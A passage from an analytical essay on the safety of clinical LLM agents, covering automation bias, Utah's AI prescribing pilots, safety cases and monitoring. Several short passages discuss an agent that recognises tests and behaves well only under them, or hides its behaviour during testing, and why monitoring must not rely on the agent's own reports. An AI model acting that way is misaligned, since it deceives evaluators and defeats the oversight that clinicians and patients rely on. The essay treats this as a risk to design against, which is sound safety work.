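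Doctors must also feel free to disagree with an AI system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that staff in some organisations don't feel safe doing so, which undermines their oversight even if they have noticed a mistake.

### How often do doctors catch wrong advice?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently, is older than LLMs. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs.

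*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much wrong AI suggestions can reduce radiologists' accuracy. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A real product with such a high error rate would probably lose its users' trust quickly, so these figures don't predict what happens in a hospital.

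In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested advice from an LLM that cited its sources. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions alone, then could change each answer after seeing the LLM's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

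The average does not show a problem with the citations. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no citation that supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that showing doctors more reasons makes them better safeguards. In a randomised study by Jabbour and others, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

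Many of Chanda's doctors gave up correct answers after seeing the machine's, even though they had committed to their own first, as is commonly suggested. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others in which doctors saw the AI's answer either before or after giving their own. Both groups diagnosed better than with conventional resources, but working with the AI did not automatically make them better than the AI alone.

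Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to an LLM scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A doctor who rejects much of a system's advice isn't necessarily a good safeguard, because the rejected advice may have been right.

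*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of a pathology model that was not an LLM. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. A plausible reason is that pathologists judge the tissue themselves, so they have information that doesn't come from the model.

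Suppose a clinic's agent proposes 10,000 orders a year and 50 are dangerous. A doctor who catches 92 percent of the dangerous orders, as Chanda's doctors did without a supporting citation, lets 4 through, while one who catches 35 percent lets about 33 through. Both counts are optimistic, because the rates come from doctors who already had the right answer.

### An LLM that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by using an LLM to check the decisions of its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, reads their notes in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a warning that they must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician, who has seen the patient, still has the final say.

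*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without access to the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the visits with access. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which made the model.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, enrolled 9,691 patients and tracked their outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, and reviewers attributed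 no serious harm to the tool.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice. In this trial, trusting the advice too little was probably a bigger problem than trusting it too much.

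The second check mattered for some patients. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent a child home with an undetected heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial's overall result suggests that such cases were too rare, or the benefits too slow to appear, to change the 14-day failure rate much.

Penda's developers found that whether clinicians used the advice depended on its timing and the threshold for alerts. They first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Clinicians also ignored red alerts when there were too many. A hospital that asks a doctor to approve an agent's orders would face both problems.

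### Can reviewers keep their skill?

In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. But experience comes from making decisions, and an oncologist who only approves an agent's orders makes far fewer of them. The hospital could still list that oncologist as its safeguard long after they had lost the ability to catch wrong orders.

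The risk may be greatest for trainees, who could approve orders for years without ever learning to choose a drug themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat LLMs as answer engines may not learn to list possible diagnoses themselves. Much of the support for this warning in emergency medicine comes from opinion articles and surveys.

Penda's experience suggests the opposite. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had it. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, but the independent reviewers' lower error counts make real learning plausible. The results may differ because Penda's clinicians had to produce a plan before the tool commented on it. A cancer clinic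 could preserve some of that practice by having each oncologist treat some patients without the agent.

### Many actions and one reviewer

If the chemotherapy agent handles 40 patients a day and takes ten actions for each, an oncologist who spends one minute reviewing each action needs 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. The clinic therefore has to choose which actions the oncologist sees.

The agent could ask the clinician to approve only actions that are hard to reverse, such as drug orders and messages to patients. This saves time but makes the agent's earlier mistakes harder to see. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement can become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and further planning. By the time the agent asks the oncologist to approve gentamicin, it may have misread the drug chart at step 3 and built a consistent case on the misreading.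 The approval screen should therefore show the drug chart directly from the record.

Omissions are worse, because they give the oncologist nothing to approve. If the agent tells a patient with a fever to rest and places no order, nothing enters the approval queue. To catch the omission, the oncologist would need a separate list of everyone who reported symptoms, including those for whom the agent placed no order.

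A clinic can also let the agent act first and have a doctor review its work later. This can still help the patient if the harm develops slowly and the review comes soon enough. Otherwise the review protects only future patients, by revealing a fault the clinic can fix.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is now loosening physician review in stages. A state office can waive particular rules for a company for a limited time, and in October 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions. The AI can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

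The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of review.

| Stage | What physicians review | Who benefits if they find an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it | The patient |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact | The patient, if a few days' delay does little harm |
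| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10 percent each month, and every reported adverse event or disagreement | Mostly later patients |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second runs to the 500th. According to the state, the company must also show at least 95 percent agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed exclusions, before it can apply to leave the first stage. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full review.

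The sampling in the third stage can estimate how often the AI makes common mistakes, but it will miss many rare ones. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two are seriously wrong, a 10 percent sample has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of safety when physicians have seen the AI's recommendation. Automation bias could lead them to defer to it, which would raise agreement and give the state grounds to reduce their review. The state could guard against this by having some physicians assess patients without seeing the recommendation.

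In an older Utah pilot, the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and physicians reviewed every renewal during the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. The physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on information its AI had gathered, though the state has begun an independent review. A third company, Legion Health, has to exceed 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

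In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without that review. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

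Nolla's patients are probably fairly safe at every stage, mainly because of the short drug list and the exclusions. A wrong acne cream usually does little harm. The same stages would be much riskier for antibiotics in a chemotherapy clinic, where missing one fever can kill a patient. The state is likewise more reluctant to test uses in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage.

### Who takes the blame?

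Every prescription in the Utah pilots goes out under a physician's licence, even when no physician has seen it beforehand. Some safety researchers call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", because the clinician takes the blame for a system that someone else designed. On this view, a nominal human check doesn't reduce the risk, and it gives the company and the hospital less reason to reduce it.

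Utah has tried to keep the company responsible too. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The state also requires Nolla to have insurance that covers such harm or enough money to pay for it, and patients can still sue. These terms help an injured patient get compensation, but they don't determine how the company and the physician would share the blame. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability when its errors injure patients.

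The critics are right about the later stages. A physician who never saw a prescription could not have stopped it, so the physician's name on it provides accountability at most. The critics are less convincing about review in general. Chanda's doctors kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the LLM was wrong, and no one would have stopped those errors if the LLM had acted alone. The state's case for the first stage is therefore reasonable, provided the physicians have enough time and can get information the AI did not select.

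A clinic can test whether its own reviewers meet that standard by mixing invented orders with known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the doctors stop. Software must keep these orders from reaching the pharmacy. If the doctors catch 27 of 30, their review provides real protection. If they catch 10, the clinic should reduce their workload, improve what they see or take the action away from the agent, and it should not count their approval as protection in the meantime.

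## What must a safety case for an LLM agent argue?

The share of planted orders that doctors stop is one piece of evidence about the chemotherapy agent. The clinic will also have a list of hazards, a checker and some test results, and somebody has to decide from all this whether the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it.

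Fox and Thomson wanted developers to write one whenever a HAZOP showed a significant risk to patients. Here is how the parts they asked for might look for one of the agent's hazards:

| Part of the safety case | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Method and scope of the hazard study | A HAZOP of the agent's four tools, which did not cover the laboratory's software |
| Safety obligation | Check every antibiotic order against the kidney rule |
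| Design change | A separate program holds each order until it has read the patient's infusion dates |
| Why the change is necessary | In tests, the agent sometimes ordered gentamicin although its instructions forbade it |
| Why the change is sufficient | No order can reach the pharmacy any other way, and the record shows all the cisplatin the patient has had |

The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly. Its second half is false if some patients also get cisplatin at another hospital, and whoever writes it down has a good chance of noticing that. Stating the scope also helps, because readers can see that nobody looked for hazards in the laboratory's software.

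Fox and Thomson also wanted users to be able to open a summary of the safety case from within the program and get the full version on request. An oncologist who reads there that the kidney check covers only the clinic's own records will know to ask patients about other hospitals.

### Claims, context and evidence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to Habli and colleagues. Regulators moved from prescribing safety measures to setting goals, and operators had to argue that they met those goals. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the late 1980s. The approach suits new technology because the people who build and run it usually understand it better than the regulator, and detailed rules soon go out of date.

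Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the notation with an insulin pump. The top goal is the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context boxes define "pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use". A strategy box gives the plan, which is to deal with each hazard in the hazard log. Below it are goals for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Engineers keep splitting goals until they can support each one with a "solution", a reference to evidence such as a test report.

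Hawkins traces such notations back to Toulmin, and the arguments in Fox's systems also resembled Toulmin's scheme. The goal corresponds to Toulmin's claim, the evidence to his datum, and the strategy roughly to his warrant. But CAPSULE could add up its arguments, while people have to judge whether a safety case is convincing.

### A fragment for the chemotherapy agent

The clinic's top claim could be that the agent is acceptably safe for handling symptom reports from adult outpatients on chemotherapy. It needs some context:

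- "The agent" means one version of the model together with its instructions, its four tools and the checker.
- "Acceptably safe" means that the clinic has made each risk as low as reasonably practicable, and that the agent misses no more dangerous infections than the nurses' telephone line it replaces.
- The hazards are those in the clinic's hazard log, which staff update after every incident.

The strategy is to argue over the ways in which a patient could come to harm. Four of the sub-claims might be:

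| Sub-claim | What a rule-based system could cite | What has to stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| No patient gets gentamicin during cisplatin treatment or in the next seven days unless an oncologist decides on it | The constraint in its knowledge base | The same constraint in a separate checker, tests of the checker, and evidence that no order can bypass it |
| A doctor hears of every dangerous infection in time | The rule that turns a high temperature into an alert | Results from invented patients, and a nurse's review of a sample of real reports |
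| Messages to patients contain no dangerous advice | Its fixed list of messages | Approved sentences for urgent advice, and staff checks on a sample of the rest |
| The oncologist stops dangerous orders that the checker refers | The rules behind each recommendation, shown on the screen | A drug chart taken directly from the record, and the results of the planted orders |

The argument for the first sub-claim is almost as strong for an LLM agent as for an expert system, because ordinary software still applies a rule that an oncologist can read. The argument for the second weakens most, because a rule-based system would have asked for a temperature, while the agent has to interpret a message such as "shivering since lunch". The clinic could recover part of the old argument by adding a compulsory question about temperature and letting ordinary software raise the alert. It would then need the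 agent's judgement only for patients who have no thermometer or whose infection causes no fever.

The definition of "acceptably safe" also needs care. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) separates choosing a safety threshold, which is a value judgement, from claiming that a system meets it, which is a matter of fact. Suppose that in testing the agent alerts a doctor to all 300 invented patients with dangerous infections. Its true miss rate could still be about 1 percent. If the clinic gets 10,000 reports a year and 2 in 100 involve a dangerous infection, the agent could miss about two of the 200 infections each year. The clinic cannot settle whether that is acceptable by further testing.

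A safety case can at least start from a comparison with current practice. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires that must identify 95 percent of the active fires it photographs and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers what prevents harm, such as the checker. Confidence arguments give reasons to believe the risk argument, for example that experienced people compiled the hazard log. Operational arguments cover what must happen in daily use, such as a doctor answering referrals at night. GSN has markers that link the three, so a reader can follow how the clinic prevents kidney damage without reading about staff qualifications.

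### What part of the system should the argument cover?

Habli and colleagues at the University of York start from the whole setting in which people use an AI system. They call their proposal the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded, and build it from four modules:

1. The ethics module argues that benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
2. The system module argues that the system is safe both inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
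3. A module for purpose-specific models argues that a model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that come from the system's hazards.
4. A module for general-purpose models argues that each dangerous capability either cannot cause unacceptable outcomes or is under sufficient control.

For the clinic, the ethics module would cover whether the risk is shared fairly among patients, which an average miss rate does not show. If the agent overlooks more infections in patients who write poor English, those patients bear most of the risk, while others benefit from the quicker replies.

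The York group's best illustration of how a hazard can shape a model concerns sepsis. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can be dangerous, and the model recommended a large one in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then changed one of the model's inputs and added a penalty to its training:

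penalty = weight × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Changes of up to 0.75 units carry no penalty, and the penalty for larger changes grows with the excess. After retraining, the rate of sudden changes fell to 8 percent. This is a large improvement, but the model still recommended them more than twice as often as clinicians made them, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the patients.

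The clinic usually can't do the same with a vendor's LLM. It could put the hazard into the instructions or the checker, but it doesn't control most of the training. Its safety case would therefore depend on the system module and on whatever evidence the vendor can provide for the fourth.

Bloomfield and Rushby would have the clinic rely on the model as little as possible. They distinguish a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which the safety argument is based on the AI's own good behaviour, from a "dependability" perspective, in which it is based on simpler components that guard the AI. Many nuclear power stations use three layers of systems, with one to run the plant efficiently, a second to keep it within safe limits, and a third to shut it down if necessary. Engineers base the safety guarantee on the third, and the other two make shutdowns rare.

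The kidney sub-claim fits this pattern well, since a simple program can compare a drug with a date. The infection sub-claim doesn't, because a guard would itself need AI to understand patients' messages. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards give much weaker assurance. The clinic could avoid the problem by sending every report to a nurse unless the patient has answered "no" to a fixed list of questions about fever, shivering and confusion. That would be safer, but the nurses would get back much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

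Guards also don't help against a hazard nobody has identified. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. It attributes the failures to faults in the requirements, often caused by poor hazard analysis. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A clinic that wants to learn from aviation should therefore put at least as much effort into its hazard log as into its checker.

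### Safety cases for frontier models

AI companies and government institutes have developed another kind of safety case, mainly about the model. In an influential 2024 framework, Clymer and others set out four types of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may be incapable of causing one, outside controls may prevent it from doing so, it may be trustworthy enough not to, or credible AI advisers may judge it safe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built on this with a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and with a sketch of a safety case based on controls.

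These cases don't address the clinic's question. Clymer and others define a catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so a model that never causes one could still miss an infection every week.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the frontier work from the standpoint of safety engineering. Habli also co-wrote the BIG argument, so the critics have their own approach to defend. Their main complaint is that frontier cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They want a developer's case to cover the choice of training data, later training, release and subsequent monitoring.

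They also find faults in how people have built these arguments. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. A reader can't tell whether a model failed the tests because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out.

The frontier researchers have a reasonable defence, some of which appears in the critics' account. Clymer and others chose to focus on deployment and wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about further training. Later work by Hilton and others discusses development and lists open problems, including what the top claim should be. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't examine every clinic that might use it, but it can test for capabilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, such as the model's ability to hide its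 behaviour during tests. Habli and colleagues agree that such testing is essential.

The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks. An engineer can calculate how thickening a wing spar will affect its strength, but a developer who removes documents from the training data has to test the model to find out what changed. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own GSN case covering the whole life of a model, but much of its evidence consists of placeholders such as "an X% decrease" in harmful outputs. They are right that developers should record and justify their decisions, but those records would support much less confidence than the design records of an aircraft.

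A clinic would benefit most from different evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to people building applications on it. The chemotherapy clinic would like to know how reliably the model follows written instructions in long tasks, how often it overlooks facts in long records, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing it. Only the vendor can say how much notice it gives, and it is better placed than any clinic to measure the other two.

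### The Nimrod and the search for reassurance

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case, but the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. He called the existing one "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins reports.

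Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, attributes such failures to bias as well as bad workmanship. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The risk is greater if they write the case after the design is finished, when admitting a problem is expensive.

The clinic could easily make this mistake. Suppose a team has spent a year on the agent and now has to support the claim that a doctor is told about every dangerous infection. It will probably collect the tests that the agent passed. If the agent fails to recognise an infection in a patient who mentions only tiredness, the team may sincerely decide that the test was unfair and remove it, which leaves the easier cases to support the claim.

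LLMs could make this worse, since they can produce a fluent argument for almost any claim. Researchers have already used them to generate safety cases, but reviewing the results is still mostly manual, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). A hospital could soon receive long, well-written cases faster than its staff can check them.

Some critics would drop safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and would prefer that developers simply collect evidence. But the clinic still has to decide whether to use the agent, and if it had only test results and no stated argument, it would be harder to notice that nobody had tested the agent on infections without a fever.

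### Writing down the doubts

Hawkins's answer to Leveson is to make authors attack their own argument as they build it. After each step they ask what could make it fail, record the doubt in the diagram and choose one of five responses. For the clinic, these might be:

| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent could order gentamicin through the comments box | Rebut it: the clinic has removed the box |
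| The record may omit cisplatin from another hospital | Change the system: require a check with the patient and the other hospital before any order for gentamicin |
| The invented patients may be too easy | Add a confidence argument: explain who wrote them and how they compare with real reports |
| The doctor on call may not answer on a Friday night | Add an operational argument: show the rota and the response times |
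| The vendor may change the model | Monitor it: log the version with every order and raise an alert when it changes |

Some of these doubts count against a claim and others against its support, as with the counterarguments in Fox's systems. In the insulin pump example, a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials shows that the hazard log is incomplete, so the authors add a hazard and a new goal. Hawkins advises keeping answered doubts in a separate view, so that later readers can see what the authors considered.

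A team can still leave out the doubts it finds most awkward, so people who did not build the agent should also review the case. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. The clinic could ask a pharmacist and an oncologist from another hospital to make the strongest case that the agent is unsafe. This would give them a reason to look for the patient who mentions only tiredness.

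Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to state how confident they are, and to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose the clinic thinks it equally likely that the agent is safe or unsafe, and that a safe agent would pass its tests 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 5 percent. A pass then raises its confidence to 95 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that an unsafe agent recognises the tests and behaves as well as a safe one. An unsafe agent would then pass half the time, and the same result would justify much less confidence:

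0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) = 66 percent

Confidence also shrinks as claims are combined. A cautious method is to add up the doubts. If the clinic is 95 percent confident in each of its four sub-claims, the doubts add up to 20 percent, so it can be at least 80 percent confident that all four are true. A case with 40 sub-claims would need far stronger evidence for each to reach the same confidence.

All these probabilities are judgements, and a team that wants to use its agent can choose generous ones, but stating them gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. Hawkins demonstrated the method only on a simplified example and left its validation to later work. Habli and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence for safety cases in general, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The reply to Leveson is therefore plausible but largely untested.

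### After the model changes

The clinic's top claim refers to one version of the model, so it no longer covers the agent once the vendor installs another. The clinic can still use much of its evidence if it has recorded which claim each item supports.

| Sub-claim | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Kidney damage | Keep the tests of the checker, and confirm that the new model's orders still go through it |
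| Missed infections | Repeat the tests |
| Dangerous advice | Keep the approved sentences, and check a new sample of the other messages |
| The oncologist's review | Repeat the planted orders, because the new model may explain wrong orders more persuasively |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard pattern for such updates. Developers compare the new version with the old one, link performance measures to individual claims and keep a way to return to the earlier version. The comparison also needs a fixed limit. If the clinic accepts any version whose miss rate for infections is at most half a percentage point higher than the last version's, six updates could raise the rate by three percentage points and still pass every comparison.

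The safety case can also go out of date even if nobody updates the agent. An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions may gradually behave differently from the one the clinic tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends checking new information before the agent stores it in long-term memory, and saving earlier states so that developers can restore them. It also recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports.

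Several researchers want to connect such monitoring to the safety case. In a dynamic safety case, results from daily use raise or lower confidence in particular claims. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits this idea to Denney and others. According to *CUBICS* (2026), many existing monitors report only whether a system has broken a limit, which makes it hard to tell how much confidence remains.

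One approach updates a probability by counting. With no other information, a simple estimate of the agent's miss rate is:

(misses + 1) / (cases + 2)

After 300 invented patients and no misses, this gives an estimated miss rate of 1/302, or 0.33 percent. Suppose the agent then misses 2 of the first 100 real infections. The estimate rises to 3/402, or 0.75 percent, which may still be within the clinic's limit. But combining the results assumes that the agent is equally likely to miss an infection in either group. If that were true, there would be only about a 6 percent chance that both misses would fall among the 100 real patients, which suggests that it isn't. The clinic should examine the results for real patients separately and reconsider whether the invented cases were too easy.

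The clinic can't count those misses from its log alone. If the agent wrongly tells a patient to rest and the patient later goes to another hospital, the log will show only a completed conversation. To find such cases, a nurse could telephone a random sample of patients the agent did not refer, and the clinic could ask nearby hospitals about admissions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for medical imaging, ACR Assess-AI, which combines automated monitoring across several healthcare facilities with expert review and follow-up investigations.

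*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring LLM agents describe individual safeguards but do not connect the original requirements, the results from daily use and the documents an auditor would need. A clinic would currently have to make many of those connections itself.

The clinic should also decide in advance what to do if a claim in the safety case fails. Hawkins recommends restricting or stopping a system while people assess the problem. If the agent misses too many infections, the clinic could go back to sending every symptom report to a nurse until it has found the cause and repeated the tests. To do this, it has to keep enough nurses who can still assess the reports.

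## Why were the 1990s methods seldom adopted, and what might change that?

By 2003, Fox's group had published advice to keep a hazard log, test the checker and write down doubts. Few suppliers of medical software followed it. Fox told Muehlhauser in 2014 that his group's systems had succeeded clinically, but that its attempts to make commercial products manage safety actively had not gained enough acceptance. He called this a serious cause for concern.

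### What Fox thought had gone wrong

Fox had expected AI researchers to accept a duty of care towards anyone their systems might harm, much as everyone expects a drug company to show that its product is safe before selling it. He later called this naive. Companies that turned the research into products concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and "safety always takes a back seat". Fox thought they also had a reason not to examine safety too closely, because AI safety trials, like drug trials, are expensive and can reveal that a product is less effective than its maker claims.

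He was also surprised that software developers seemed so sure that the worst case would not happen, or that someone else would deal with it if it did. Most AI researchers, as far as he could tell, saw safety as irrelevant to interesting science or as science fiction. He concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation much like the drug industry's, and advised researchers to help shape it.

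This is one man's account, and he had a stake in the matter because companies had commercialised some of his group's technology. He may have found it easier to blame the market than the method. But Fox and Thomson had earlier recorded some evidence for his account. Many of the decision support systems available in 2003 seemed to depend on disclaimers for legal protection. One supplier had evidently considered bad advice, at least as a risk to itself, since it accepted no responsibility for its expert system's "accuracy, completeness, or usefulness".

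### Cost, upkeep and a small market

Fox and Thomson conceded that formal methods were difficult, that few people had the skills to use them, and that the extra cost could discourage companies from building clinical products at all. These obstacles explain why suppliers did not prove their software correct, but not why they also skipped the cheaper methods. A limited HAZOP takes a few people who know the clinic perhaps two days.

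Keeping a rule base current was another burden, because medical knowledge changes often and research sometimes shows that an accepted practice is hazardous. If a specialist spends an hour on each of 300 rules every two years, the reviews alone take 150 hours a year. Someone then has to change the rules, test how they interact with the others and update the safety case. But any expert system needed most of this work, with or without the safety methods, and a supplier that could not afford it soon had no product.

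The 1990s methods were probably seldom adopted mainly because expert systems themselves were little used. MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, and OaSiS was still a prototype in 1996. Few people will pay to prevent accidents in a product that has few users and no known victims. Fox pointed out that it took quite a few boiler explosions before steam engines were fitted with governors.

That explanation is weaker for the period after clinical software became common. Fox's own explanation fits that period better, but it omits the role of customers. A supplier that puts customers first will write a safety case if hospitals refuse to buy without one, and evidence from England suggests that many hospitals never asked for one.

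### Who would have been liable?

Fox and Thomson knew of no court case, in Europe, America or elsewhere, that had settled who was responsible when a decision support system gave bad advice. They consulted risk managers at Cancer Research UK, the successor to Fox's old institute, and obtained an independent legal opinion. They concluded that:

- A supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care to patients, and to clinicians who used the system in good faith.
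- The duty would probably extend to companies that sold a system they had not developed.
- Disclaimers would offer limited protection, even if users had to accept them first.
- Insurance might limit a supplier's exposure but could not repair its reputation.

A supplier with a duty of care would normally show that it had taken reasonable care by pointing to accepted practice, but Fox and Thomson found no generally accepted standards for decision support. A supplier that produced a safety case therefore could not be sure that a court would count it in the supplier's favour, and a supplier without one could argue that nobody else had one either. The lack of standards may have discouraged adoption as much as the cost did.

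They took their answer to how much care is enough from industries such as power and aerospace, where developers must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase accepts that safety work brings diminishing returns. In British practice, an organisation should usually adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Here is how that might work for kidney damage in the chemotherapy clinic, with invented figures:

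| Measure | Cost per year | Serious cases prevented | Cost per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks every order against the kidney rule | £10,000 | 1 every 2 years | £20,000 |
| A live link shows cisplatin given at other hospitals | £60,000 | 1 every 10 years | £600,000 |
| A second oncologist approves every order | £150,000 | 1 every 50 years | £7.5 million |

The clinic could probably defend leaving out the second oncologist, but hardly the checker. Whether to buy the link is arguable and depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, the link costs £60,000 per case and the clinic should probably buy it. An LLM agent's rate of rare errors is very uncertain, so a clinic can't settle what is proportionate by calculation alone.

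### England's two standards

England put much of this advice into two official standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other bodies that use their products. Both call for a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the health service introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018.

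A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own. In the chemotherapy example, the manufacturer's safety case could cover duplicate orders when the ordering system is slow, but only the clinic's could cover who answers the phone on a Friday night. The standards cover almost any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, so they would apply to an LLM agent whether or not it counted as a medical device.

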